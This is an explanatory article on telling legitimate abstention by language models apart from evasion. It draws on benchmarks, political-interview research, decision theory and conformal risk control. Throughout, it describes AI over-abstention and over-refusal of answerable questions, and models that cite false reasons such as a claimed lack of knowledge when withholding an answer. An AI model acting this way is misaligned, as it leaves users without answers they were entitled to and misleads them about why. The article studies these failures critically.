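# When abstaining is a correct answer and when it is evasion

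## What it means to abstain, refuse, hedge or evade

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce a fluent reply to almost any question, including many it can't answer well. A model abstains when it withholds a definite answer and instead replies with "I don't know" or a request for something it needs. Abstaining can spare the user a false answer, but it can also deprive them of a true one, and the wording can be the same in both cases.

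*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of test questions for this behaviour, gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed the steroid prednisone at 5 mg per kilogram of body weight. The owner asks how much to give. Without the dog's weight no number is right, and the best reply points that out. Suppose the owner asks again and adds that the dog weighs 20 kg. The answer is now 100 mg. If the model still replies that it can't say, the same reply that was correct before may now be an evasion. It may also be defensible. If the prescribed rate is dangerously high, for example, the model would have a reason to hold back or attach a warning, but it should then give that reason.

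### The terms

*Abstention* means withholding a definite answer, whether by saying "I don't know", pointing out a fault in the question or asking for missing information. The last of these is called *clarification*, and it is the most useful form for the dog owner, who can supply the missing information in one more message. *Refusal* means declining a request because answering would be harmful or against a rule, whether or not the model could answer. *Hedging* means answering while expressing doubt or being less specific, as in "roughly 100 mg, but check with the vet". *Evasion* means withholding an answer the model could properly have given, making that answer vague, or giving something other than the real reason for not answering.

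Over-abstention is a pattern of abstaining on questions the model would have answered well enough for the stakes. Over-refusal is a pattern of refusing harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones.

Some researchers draw these lines elsewhere. Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that refrains from answering directly as abstention, including caveats and partial answers. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and includes refusals over harm. It also allows for partial abstention, as when a model claims it can't answer and then guesses. The hedged reply about 100 mg could therefore count as an answer in one study and as an abstention in another, so an abstention rate means little unless readers know which definition was used.

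### Good grounds for not answering

A model can have three good reasons to withhold an answer: the question has no answer as asked, the model lacks the knowledge to answer it, or answering would do harm. Wen and colleagues group the research in the same way, under the perspectives of the query, model knowledge and human values.

Kirichenko and colleagues sort unanswerable questions into six kinds: questions whose answer nobody knows, questions with a false premise, questions of personal viewpoint, questions about events after the model's training, questions that lack needed context (the dog's weight) and questions where the user's intention is unclear. Questions about recent events fit this list slightly less well, because they have answers that this particular model lacks. They could equally be classed under model knowledge.

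Wen and colleagues group safety, privacy, fairness and requests for the model's own opinions under human values. The last of these is more debatable, because a model that lists several perspectives without preferring one may be properly modest about a contested matter, or it may be evading a question on which the evidence is fairly clear.

The survey also puts the framework into a formula. Take a question *x* and a candidate answer *y*. The system designer defines three scores between 0 and 1: *a(x)* for how far the question can be answered, *c(x, y)* for the model's confidence in the answer, and *h* for how well the question and the answer fit human values. A refusal function *r(x, y)* then runs from 0 (give the answer) to 1 (abstain fully):

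- if any of the three scores is 0, *r* = 1;
- if all of them are 1, *r* = 0;
- otherwise *r* = *M(a, c, h)*, where *M* is a rule of the designer's choosing, such as a weighted average or a set of thresholds.

When the dog's weight is unknown, *a* is 0 and the model should abstain whatever the other scores are. Once the owner has given the weight, *a* is 1 and *c* is close to 1, because the calculation is easy. The decision then depends on *h* and *M*, which reflect how much the designer worries about dosing advice. Many ordinary questions fall in this middle region, where the framework helps organise the decision but doesn't determine it.

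The framework leaves out evasion in two places. First, Wen and colleagues count ignoring or reframing the question as a failure to follow instructions, not as abstention. That is a reasonable boundary for a survey of methods that make models abstain, but it excludes the replies that look most like a politician's. Second, the formula measures the degree to which the system withholds an answer but has no term for the reason the system gives the user. A model that withholds an answer because of a safety rule and writes "I don't know" gets the same *r* = 1 as a model that openly cites the rule. The survey does discuss over-abstention as a side effect of some training methods, so it omits only covert non-answers and false reasons.

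### Confidence, coverage and selective risk

Judging whether a model should have answered requires an estimate of how likely it was to be right. This estimate is called confidence. The model may state it in words, or a researcher may compute it from the model's internal probabilities. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 90% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 90% confidence are correct.

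Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It is 90% confident on 50 of them and would get 45 right, 60% confident on another 30 and would get 18 right, and 20% confident on the remaining 20 and would get 4 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but the user's experience still depends on which questions it answers. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those.

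| Rule | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 67 | 33 | 33% |
| Answer at 60% confidence or more | 80% | 63 | 17 | 21% |
| Answer only at 90% | 50% | 45 | 5 | 10% |

Each stricter rule lowers the risk but gives up some correct answers. Under the strictest rule, the model withholds 50 answers, of which 22 would have been right. Four of those 22 come from the group where the model had a one-in-five chance of being right, so abstaining was sensible rather than evasive, even though those guesses would have been correct. The other 18, from the 60% group, are harder to judge because the threshold for answering depends on how serious an error would be.

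Calibration alone does not enable a model to choose well which questions to answer. If the same model reported 67% confidence on all 100 questions, it would still be perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which questions to skip. Coverage alone doesn't show whether a model chooses well either. A model that answered only the 50 questions it was least sure of would also have 50% coverage, but its selective risk would be 56%. None of these quantities takes into account the reason a model gives for abstaining.

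### How people evade

Scholars of political interviews have studied the non-answers that the survey sets aside. In *Answers and evasions*, Clayman (2001) distinguished overt from covert resistance to a question, drawing mainly on more than 100 news interviews from the United States and England. A speaker who resists overtly admits it and then limits the damage, for instance by asking permission to change the subject or by giving a justification. The Labour politician Peter Shore, asked whether he would serve in a cabinet committed to unilateral nuclear disarmament, simply said he would not answer. A speaker who resists covertly tries to conceal it.

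Covert evasion can rest on a single qualifying word. In 1995 an interviewer asked John Deutch, then US deputy secretary of defense, about reports that American troops had been exposed to chemical weapons in the Gulf War. Deutch denied any "widespread" use. Asked whether there was any use, he denied "offensive" use by Iraqi troops. Asked about accidental exposure, he went back to "widespread". Each denial was narrower than the question. But Clayman also points out that the evidence may not have supported a flat denial, and in that case the qualifiers were good hedging. The transcript alone does not show whether Deutch was evading or hedging.

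Clayman is wary of the word "evasion" because it implies wrongdoing, and the person who gave the reply may see it as a fair response to a flawed question. A listener may also misjudge a roundabout answer, taking the opening remarks for a dodge before hearing the answer.

In 1993, the psychologists Peter Bull and Kate Mayer published a catalogue of techniques for not replying to questions. The version in Bull's *The analysis of political equivocation by British political leaders* (2025) lists 43. Some techniques, such as declining to answer, are open about the evasion, but others are not. University of York's *Theresa May–the evasive Prime Minister* reports Bull's finding that 43% of May's evasive responses ignored the question without acknowledging it, and that another 26% answered a version she had modified.

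A list of 43 is too long for most annotators and leaves too few examples of each type to train a classifier. *"I Never Said That"* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024) condensed the older typologies into nine labels under three levels of clarity and applied them to 3,445 question-and-answer pairs from interviews with four US presidents. These labels became the basis of CLARITY, a task at SemEval 2026, a competition where research teams build systems for the same language problem. The right-hand column below shows what each label might look like in a reply to the dog owner who has stated the weight.

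| Clarity | Label | Meaning | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | Gives the information in the form requested | "100 mg." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | Gives it without stating it outright | "Five times her weight in kilograms." |
| Ambivalent | General | Too unspecific | "Doses for dogs go by body weight." |
| Ambivalent | Partial | Gives one component only | "More than one 50 mg tablet." |
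| Ambivalent | Dodging | Ignores the question | "Dogs need plenty of water in summer." |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | Starts on topic, then makes another point | "Prednisone is a common steroid, and it can make dogs thirsty." |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | Acknowledges the question and refuses | "I can't give medication doses." |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | Says the answer is unknown to the speaker | "I don't know how much she needs." |
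| Clear non-reply | Clarification | Asks for clarification | "Do you mean per day or per dose?" |

"Claims ignorance" and "declining to answer" thus differ from dodging and deflection in that the listener can recognise them as non-answers. Thomas and colleagues deliberately made no assumptions about the speaker's intent, so "claims ignorance" covers both a truthful "I don't know" and a false one. *EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026), a dataset of executives' answers to financial analysts, instead classes an explicit refusal as "fully evasive", the same label it gives to an answer that ignores the question.

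Annotators agreed almost perfectly when telling clear replies from clear non-replies, with a kappa of 0.97 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Kappa fell to 0.65 for telling clear replies from ambivalent ones. Automatic systems had trouble with similar distinctions. Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report in *SemEval-2026 Task 6* that the best entry had a macro-F1 of 0.89 on the three levels of clarity but 0.68 on the nine labels, which was no better than the organisers' baseline. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each label, then averages over the labels.

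In *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Tran Tan and Dinh Thien (2026) report that the best system they tested scored 0.82 on claims of ignorance, 0.72 on declining and 1.00 on clarification, but only 0.30 on dodging and 0.31 on deflection. It caught fewer than one in five of the true dodges and labelled most of the rest as implicit, general or deflecting replies. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien suspect that step-by-step reasoning can lead a system to read a specific meaning into vague language. The high scores deserve some caution, because Syed and Pedersen (2026), in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, counted only 23 clear non-replies among the 308 test answers. The low score on dodging fits the organisers' general finding that dodging, deflection, general and implicit replies are hard to tell apart.

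Classifiers can also mistake hedging for evasion. Syed and Pedersen found that their classifier labelled direct answers as ambivalent when the speaker used tentative words, and that it could miss a non-reply that contained a few concrete facts. In the financial data of Ma and colleagues, 52% of their model's errors were direct answers that it marked as partly evasive, typically because of phrases like "we do expect". If such a classifier were used to count a language model's evasions, it would probably miss many subtle ones and count some honest expressions of doubt as evasion.

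### Three questions to ask of a non-answer

Because wording is a poor guide, the evidence has to come from what the model could do and how its behaviour changes. A forced-answer test, which repeats the question with abstention ruled out, directly checks whether the model could have answered well enough. A single correct answer may be a lucky guess, so the test needs many questions. The accuracy that counts as "well enough" also depends on the stakes. A 60% chance of being right is enough for a pub quiz but not for a drug dose.

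A model that takes the harm of an error into account should abstain more when an error would do more harm, and answer more freely when it would do little. If its abstentions don't change with the stakes, they are more likely to come from habit than judgment. Abstaining more when the stakes are high is weaker evidence of judgment, because a model that only reacts to vocabulary, declining whenever a medical word appears, will also look sensitive to stakes.

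One test of evasion is whether the reason given for not answering is the real one. A reply can fail this test without any intent to mislead. Ma and colleagues distinguish evasion from deception because deception involves false statements, while an evasive speaker can avoid the point without saying anything untrue. They still call evasion strategic, which suits an executive facing analysts, but a language model may have no strategy. If the people who rate its replies during training favour polite refusals of medical questions, the model can acquire a habit of declining them and giving whatever explanation usually accompanies a refusal. The person asking still goes without an answer, and a false explanation leads them to try the wrong way of getting one.

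The "real" reason can then mean the factor that produced the non-answer, and one can test for it by changing that factor. Suppose a model replies that it needs the dog's weight. If the owner supplies the weight and the model still declines, now citing a rule about medication, the missing weight may never have mattered. Or both reasons may have applied from the start, each sufficient by itself. In that case, the first reply was true but incomplete, because it didn't tell the owner that supplying the weight would not be enough to get an answer.

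## Decision theory: how the cost of an error sets the threshold for answering

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, provides a way to calculate how sure a model should be before it answers a pub quiz question or recommends a drug dose. Once someone has assigned a value to a wrong answer and to no answer, simple algebra gives the probability of being correct above which the model should answer.

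C. K. Chow, an engineer at the computer maker Burroughs, applied this idea to machines that read badly printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) set a cost for each possible outcome and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. The machine could reject a character instead of naming it. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for rejecting and the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

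### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs *L* points and abstaining earns 0. If the model's best answer has probability *q* of being right, answering earns on average

*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−*L*) = *q* − *L*(1 − *q*).

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0, which happens when

*q* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

The fraction on the right is the answering threshold. If the penalty for an error is three times the reward for a correct answer, *L* is 3 and the threshold is 75%. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain, even though the answer is more likely right than wrong.

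Chow's own version uses a different scale, with a loss of 1 for an error and *c* for a rejection. The machine rejects when the chance of error, 1 − *q*, is above *c*. Setting *c* = 1/(1 + *L*) gives the same rule.

The earlier example of 100 questions left open whether a model should answer the 30 on which it was 60% confident. The table shows the total score under each policy as the penalty rises.

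| Policy | *L* = 0 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 67 | 34 | −32 | −230 |
| Answer at 60% confidence or more | 63 | 46 | 12 | −90 |
| Answer only at 90% | 45 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| *Threshold from Chow's rule* | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Answering the 60% group adds 6 points when *L* is 1 and loses 18 when *L* is 3. When *L* is 9, answering even the 90% group adds nothing, so the model would do as well by abstaining on every question. No other policy based on the same probabilities can beat Chow's rule, because the total is a sum over questions and the rule takes the better option on each.

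### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so *L* and the threshold are both 0. Under this scoring, the expected score of the 60% guess rises from −0.6 to +0.6. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that when wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes. The list of possible answers is finite and the marking scheme accepts at least one of them, so at least one must have some chance of being accepted. Giving that answer has an expected score above 0. The proof assumes that the marker never accepts an abstention,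 so it doesn't cover questions where "I don't know" is the correct answer, such as who planted a bomb when the only evidence is that two people ran away.

Changing the penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses one point, it scores −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. Any penalty above about 0.08 of a point puts GPT-5-mini ahead. Kalai and colleagues also examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave a little.

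A test can remove the incentive to guess either by penalising errors or by giving credit for abstaining, and the two methods are equivalent. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −*L*. Adding *L* to each score and then dividing by 1 + *L* gives 1, *L*/(1 + *L*) and 0. Neither step changes which option is best, so a penalty of *L* for errors has the same effect on a rational test-taker as a reward of *L*/(1 + *L*) for abstaining. With *L* = 3, abstaining earns 0.75, while a guess with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 on average.

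The reward for abstaining is thus the same number as the threshold, and a threshold *t* corresponds to a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). (In an earlier version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, pair a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but their own formula gives 3.)

### The value of silence

So far an abstention has been worth nothing, good or bad. In practice its worth depends on what the user does next. Call this value *v*, measured on the same scale as the other scores. The model should answer when *q* − *L*(1 − *q*) is greater than *v*, which gives

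*q* > (*L* + *v*) / (1 + *L*).

The table keeps *L* at 3 and varies only what happens after the model abstains.

| After the abstention | *v* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The user is as badly off as after an error | −3 | 0% |
| The user must act at once and guesses, with an even chance of being right | −1 | 50% |
| The user neither gains nor loses | 0 | 75% |
| An expert who is right 95% of the time answers at no cost | 0.8 | 95% |

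The last row is a case of a general rule. If someone else will answer without delay or a fee and is right with probability *h*, then *v* = *h* − *L*(1 − *h*), and the threshold is exactly *h*, whatever the penalty. The model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than that person. Delay and fees lower the threshold. If waiting for the expert takes 1 point off the user's payoff, *v* falls to −0.2 and the threshold to 70%.

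Right-or-wrong grading can also be read as the case in the first row. It scores an abstention the same as an error, and the threshold for answering is 0% whenever abstaining is as bad as being wrong.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, build a system on this principle. They set the reward for abstaining at the value of the fallback, such as a human expert or a stronger model. While the language model reasons through a problem, a small network reads its internal state and estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct. When the estimate drops below the fallback's value, the model stops and abstains. On olympiad mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for simpler methods of deciding when to abstain. Such an estimator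 is much easier to train for these problems than for veterinary advice, because their answers can be checked.

The value of abstaining can vary between questions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of abstaining depend on the individual case. *Evidence aggregation with ignorance in mind* (2025), which discusses when researchers should withhold a prediction, interprets this cost as the loss that remains after the audience has collected new data and made its own prediction. Under that interpretation, estimating *v* requires finding out what people do when they get no answer.

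#### Clarifying questions

*Value of Information* (2026), a framework for AI agents that communicate with people, defines the value of a clarifying question as the expected gain from its answer minus the burden of asking. Suppose the dog owner who wants a prednisone dose hasn't given the dog's weight, and the model has a 60% chance of naming the right dose if it guesses the weight from the breed. With *L* = 3, that guess is worth −0.6. If the model asks first and is then right 98% of the time, its answer is worth 0.98 − 3 × 0.02 = 0.92. Subtracting 0.1 for the owner's trouble gives *v* = 0.82. The option to ask therefore raises the threshold for answering immediately from 75% to about 95%.

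*Act or Clarify?* (2026), a study of when people ask before acting, uses a quantity called expected regret, which is how much better a person could expect to do if all uncertainty disappeared. Expected regret is an upper limit on how much trouble any single question is worth.

As *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out, the information in a reply to a question can't have positive value if it wouldn't change the agent's beliefs, its permissions, or the value of any later action. This helps distinguish clarification from stalling. If the model would decline to give a dose whatever the owner says about the weight, asking for the weight only wastes the owner's time. Such a question is a sign of evasion but not proof of it, since the model may have asked by mistake.

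#### Over-abstention as a missing cost

Over-abstention often amounts to setting *v* at 0 when it is negative. Suppose the 100 questions come from people who must act at once, so that *v* is −1 and *L* is 3. The right threshold is then 50%. A model that sets *v* at 0 will use a threshold of 75% and abstain on the 60% group. Each of those 30 abstentions loses the user 1 point, whereas an answer would have lost 0.6 on average, so abstaining loses an extra 12 points in total. Scoring abstentions as zero hides this loss.

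Developers may tend to make the same omission. A user who acts on a wrong dose can complain with a transcript attached, but someone who got no answer and guessed badly will probably never appear in the developer's records.

Besides leaving out the cost of silence, a model may abstain too much because it underestimates its own chance of being right or overestimates the harm of an error. We can't tell these causes apart from its abstentions alone, since *L* = 3 with *v* = −1 gives the same 50% threshold as *L* = 1 with *v* = 0. Conversely, a model that ignores a good human backup sets *v* too low and answers too often.

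### Stating a probability instead of deciding

"I don't know" mixes up the model's estimated chance of being right with the chance it required before answering. A model could instead give its answer with a probability and let the person who would bear the consequences of an error set the threshold. For this to work, the model's training or evaluation has to reward honest probabilities.

A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what turned out to be true. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *proper* if a forecaster cannot expect a better score by reporting anything but their real belief. A rule is *strictly proper* if the forecaster expects every other report to score worse.

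The standard example comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to play the system by forecasting something other than what they expected. For a yes-or-no matter, such as whether an answer is right, the Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A model that believes *q* and reports *p* can expect a score of

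*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is smallest when *p* = *q*. If a forecaster's true belief is 60%, the expected score is 0.24 for an honest report and 0.40 for a claim of certainty. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

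Some natural alternatives lack this property. Suppose the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With a belief of 60%, an honest report scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while claiming 100% scores 0.60, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. Plain accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, as Gneiting and Raftery note. It depends only on which option the forecaster rates as more likely, so reports of 51% and 99% score the same.

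The Brier score is also closely linked to answering thresholds. Imagine users whose thresholds *θ* are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and who each act on the model's answer only if its stated probability *p* exceeds their own threshold. Since *θ* is *L*/(1 + *L*), we can rescale each user's losses so that acting on a wrong answer means a loss of *θ* and ignoring a right one means a loss of 1 − *θ*. If the answer is wrong, the users with thresholds below *p* lose, and their losses total *p*²/2. If it is right, the users with thresholds above *p* lose, and their losses total (1 − *p*)²/2. Doubling these totals gives the Brier score. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) sets out this calculation. A good Brier score therefore means that the probabilities serve users whose stakes vary widely well on average.

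Other proper scores weight the thresholds differently. The logarithmic score, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains, gives far more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which may suit decisions about drug doses better than quiz questions. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that estimate whether a long task will succeed. The designer can choose which thresholds matter most, and reporting honest probabilities still gives the best expected score as long as every range of thresholds has some weight.

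A stated probability also makes evasion easier to spot. If a model gives its answer a 95% chance of being correct but withholds it when the penalty for an error requires only 75%, uncertainty can't be the explanation. This inference assumes that the model acts on the probabilities it states, and often it doesn't. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested whether models abstain more as the penalty for errors rises. According to Moon's summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), abstention rates barely changed, although applying a threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards would have raised their scores.

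Giving an answer with a probability is also not always better for the user than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues point out that some people disregard low-confidence warnings, so withholding a doubtful answer may be safer for them. They add that a model that gave only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would be perfectly calibrated but useless.

### Why some abstention is unavoidable

A model's confidence in some answers will fall below any reasonable threshold. One reason is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They define the *singleton rate* as the share of training examples that state a fact found only once in the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

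The argument goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If 20% of the butterflies in a large catch belong to species caught only once, then roughly 20% of future catches will probably be of species not seen before. In the same way, many birthdays that appear only once in the training text imply many that never appear. A calibrated pretrained model still answers questions about the missing birthdays with dates, nearly all of them wrong, because it imitates text in which dates usually follow such questions.

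In full, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays) and *N* is the number of training examples. With *s* at 20%, *N* at 100 million and *δ* at 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%.

The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability that the model gives to its likelier responses with the share of such responses in the training text. This is different from comparing confidence with accuracy. A model can escape the bound by making *δ* large, for instance by answering "I don't know" much more often than the phrase appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that never errs because it answers only from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise responds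 "I don't know". Errors are therefore inevitable only for calibrated pretrained models, and later training can replace them with abstentions.

Searching the web can supply some of the missing facts, but not a birthday that nobody has published. For such a question *q* is 1/365, and if abstaining scores zero, any penalty above 1/364 of a point for a wrong answer makes abstaining the better choice. But the theorem doesn't explain all invented facts. Models have often made up references to books and articles, even though most real books and articles appear many times in training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models represent these poorly.

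### Limits of the theory

Chow's rule needs the true value of *q*. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that exact probabilities are impossible to know in practice and that the losses from errors are usually unknown too. An overconfident model can follow the rule and still do harm. With *L* = 3, a model that estimates an 80% chance of being right will answer, because its expected score is 0.2. If the true chance is 60%, the expected score is actually −0.6. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the probabilities contain errors, Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and that separate thresholds for different classes of data can do better.

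An estimate of *q* only needs to be accurate enough to show which side of the threshold *q* falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an 80% threshold, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 88% or above 96%.

We can test whether a model follows the rule without knowing *q*. If its belief about a question doesn't depend on the scoring, it can't sensibly decline the question at a 50% threshold but answer it at 90%. Moon looked for such reversals in open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, stating the threshold in each prompt. In the worst case, a model's decisions on 40% of the questions were incompatible with any consistent use of the rule. Moon also found that an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a 75% threshold. With that instruction,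 the models abstained often but didn't weigh the stakes, since raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. These models are small, however, and the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did mostly abstain more as the stated threshold rose.

The stakes raise a harder problem, because they differ between users and can't be found by measuring the model. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing the expansion of an acronym with giving the wrong capacity limit for a lift. They report that OpenAI's guidance for its models only ranks a correct answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer. In the notation used here, that means *v* lies between −*L* and 1, which allows every threshold between 0% and 100%. The ranking alone therefore can't show that a model abstains too much or too little. In the earlier version of their paper,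 Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harms but call this impractical, since the harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. They propose stating a threshold in the question instead, which makes a test fair but leaves open what threshold a model should use when a user states none.

A single *L* also treats all errors alike, although answering 110 mg when the correct dose is 100 mg is a much smaller mistake than answering 1,000 mg. The general rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* can account for this difference, because the model abstains when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. The model must then estimate the size of its possible errors as well as their probability. Hedged answers such as "roughly 100 mg" need their own values, since they fall between answering and abstaining.

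Neither Chow's rule nor the refusal formula of Wen and colleagues has a term for the reason a model gives for not answering, which is their most serious gap when the goal is to tell abstention from evasion. An honest "I'm not sure enough to give you a figure" and a false "I have no information about this drug" both score 0, so a model trained on such a score has no incentive to prefer the honest version.

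Letting *v* depend on the reason given would fix part of this. An owner who is truthfully told that the model needs the dog's weight can supply it and get a dose, so the abstention is worth 0.82 in the example above. If the model would decline anyway, the owner weighs the dog for nothing and the value falls below zero. But to score replies this way, an evaluator would first have to know the real reason for the abstention.

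## Statistical guarantees: selective classification and conformal methods

A developer who can't trust a model's probabilities enough to apply Chow's rule can set a maximum error rate instead. The developer runs the model on questions with known answers, counts its errors at each level of confidence, and chooses a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate below that maximum, with a margin for chance variation in the sample. The error rate on similar new questions then has a provable upper limit, even if the confidence scores aren't true probabilities.

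### Selective classification

A *selective classifier* consists of a classifier, which proposes an answer, and a selection function, which accepts the answer or abstains. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) analysed how much coverage such a system must give up to reach a given selective risk. They began with an ideal case, in which one rule from a known set of candidates is always right. The learner keeps every candidate that fits its training examples and answers only when all the remaining candidates agree.

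Suppose a shop sells small and large dog collars, and an unknown cutoff in body weight separates the two sizes. If an 8 kg dog took the small collar and a 15 kg dog the large one, the cutoff lies somewhere between 8 and 15 kg. A learner can answer with certainty for a 5 kg dog or a 20 kg dog but must abstain for an 11 kg dog. Abstaining is correct there because the evidence fits both answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other strategy that never errs can answer more questions than this one. They also show that for linear classifiers, which separate cases with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, some distributions of cases force any learner that never errs to abstain on every case.

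Nobody can list the candidate rules for a language model, so a practical method has to accept some errors. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) started with a trained image classifier and looked for a threshold that would keep its selective risk below a target. They preferred a target to Chow's costs because meaningful costs are often hard to state, as with an autopilot that hands control back to the driver.

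Their method tries a threshold, counts the errors among the answers above it, and computes an upper limit *b* on the true error rate. With *k* errors in *m* accepted answers, *b* solves

Σ (from *j* = 0 to *k*) C(*m*, *j*) *b*^*j* (1 − *b*)^(*m* − *j*) = *δ*.

*b* is the error rate at which the probability of *k* or fewer errors is only *δ*. With *δ* at 5%, 4 errors in 100 accepted answers give a limit of 8.9%, and 5 errors give 10.2%, so a developer who wants a 10% limit can allow at most 4 errors per 100. The search tries several thresholds, and one might pass by luck, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide *δ* by the number of tries.

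They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a network that was right 93.5% of the time. With *δ* at 0.1%, they got these results on new images:

| Target for selective risk | Coverage | Actual selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |

The network could cut its error rate from about 6.5% to under 1% by abstaining on about a fifth of the images. This worked because its confidence was usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The proof doesn't require this, but when confidence separates right from wrong answers poorly, the guaranteed limit on the error rate may be far from the target.

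### Conformal risk control, step by step

Selective risk, the error rate among the answers a model gives, is awkward to control because it can rise as the confidence threshold rises. Suppose a model has three candidate answers, with confidence 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and only the last is wrong. Its selective risk is 33% at a threshold of 0.7, 50% at 0.8 and 100% at 0.9.

*Conformal risk control*, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, requires a measure of error that never rises as the system becomes stricter. For abstention, a suitable measure is the share of all questions that the model answers and gets wrong. A higher threshold can only turn answers into abstentions, so this share can only fall or stay the same. With a target of 10% and 99 calibration questions, the steps are:

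1. Choose a score for the model's confidence.
2. Collect 99 questions with known answers, from the same source as the questions the model will face.
3. Have the model answer all of them, and record each score and whether the answer is right.
4. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers with scores at or above it.
5. Use the lowest threshold at which (wrong answers + 1) / (99 + 1) is at most 10%.

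The last step allows at most 9 wrong answers. For a fairly weak model, the counts might look like this:

| Threshold | Answered | Answered and wrong | (Wrong + 1) / 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 66 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 60 | 33 | 34% |
| 0.6 | 35 | 18 | 19% |
| **0.8** | **20** | **9** | **10%** |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 5% |

Among these thresholds, 0.8 is the lowest that passes. The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next question, which the method counts as wrong in advance. If the developer could also see the result for that question, they would pick the lowest threshold with at most 10 wrong answers among all 100. If the order of the questions carries no information, a condition called exchangeability, the new question is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its chance of being among the wrong answers is at most 10%. The threshold the developer actually uses is at least as strict, so the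 chance of a wrong answer can't be higher.

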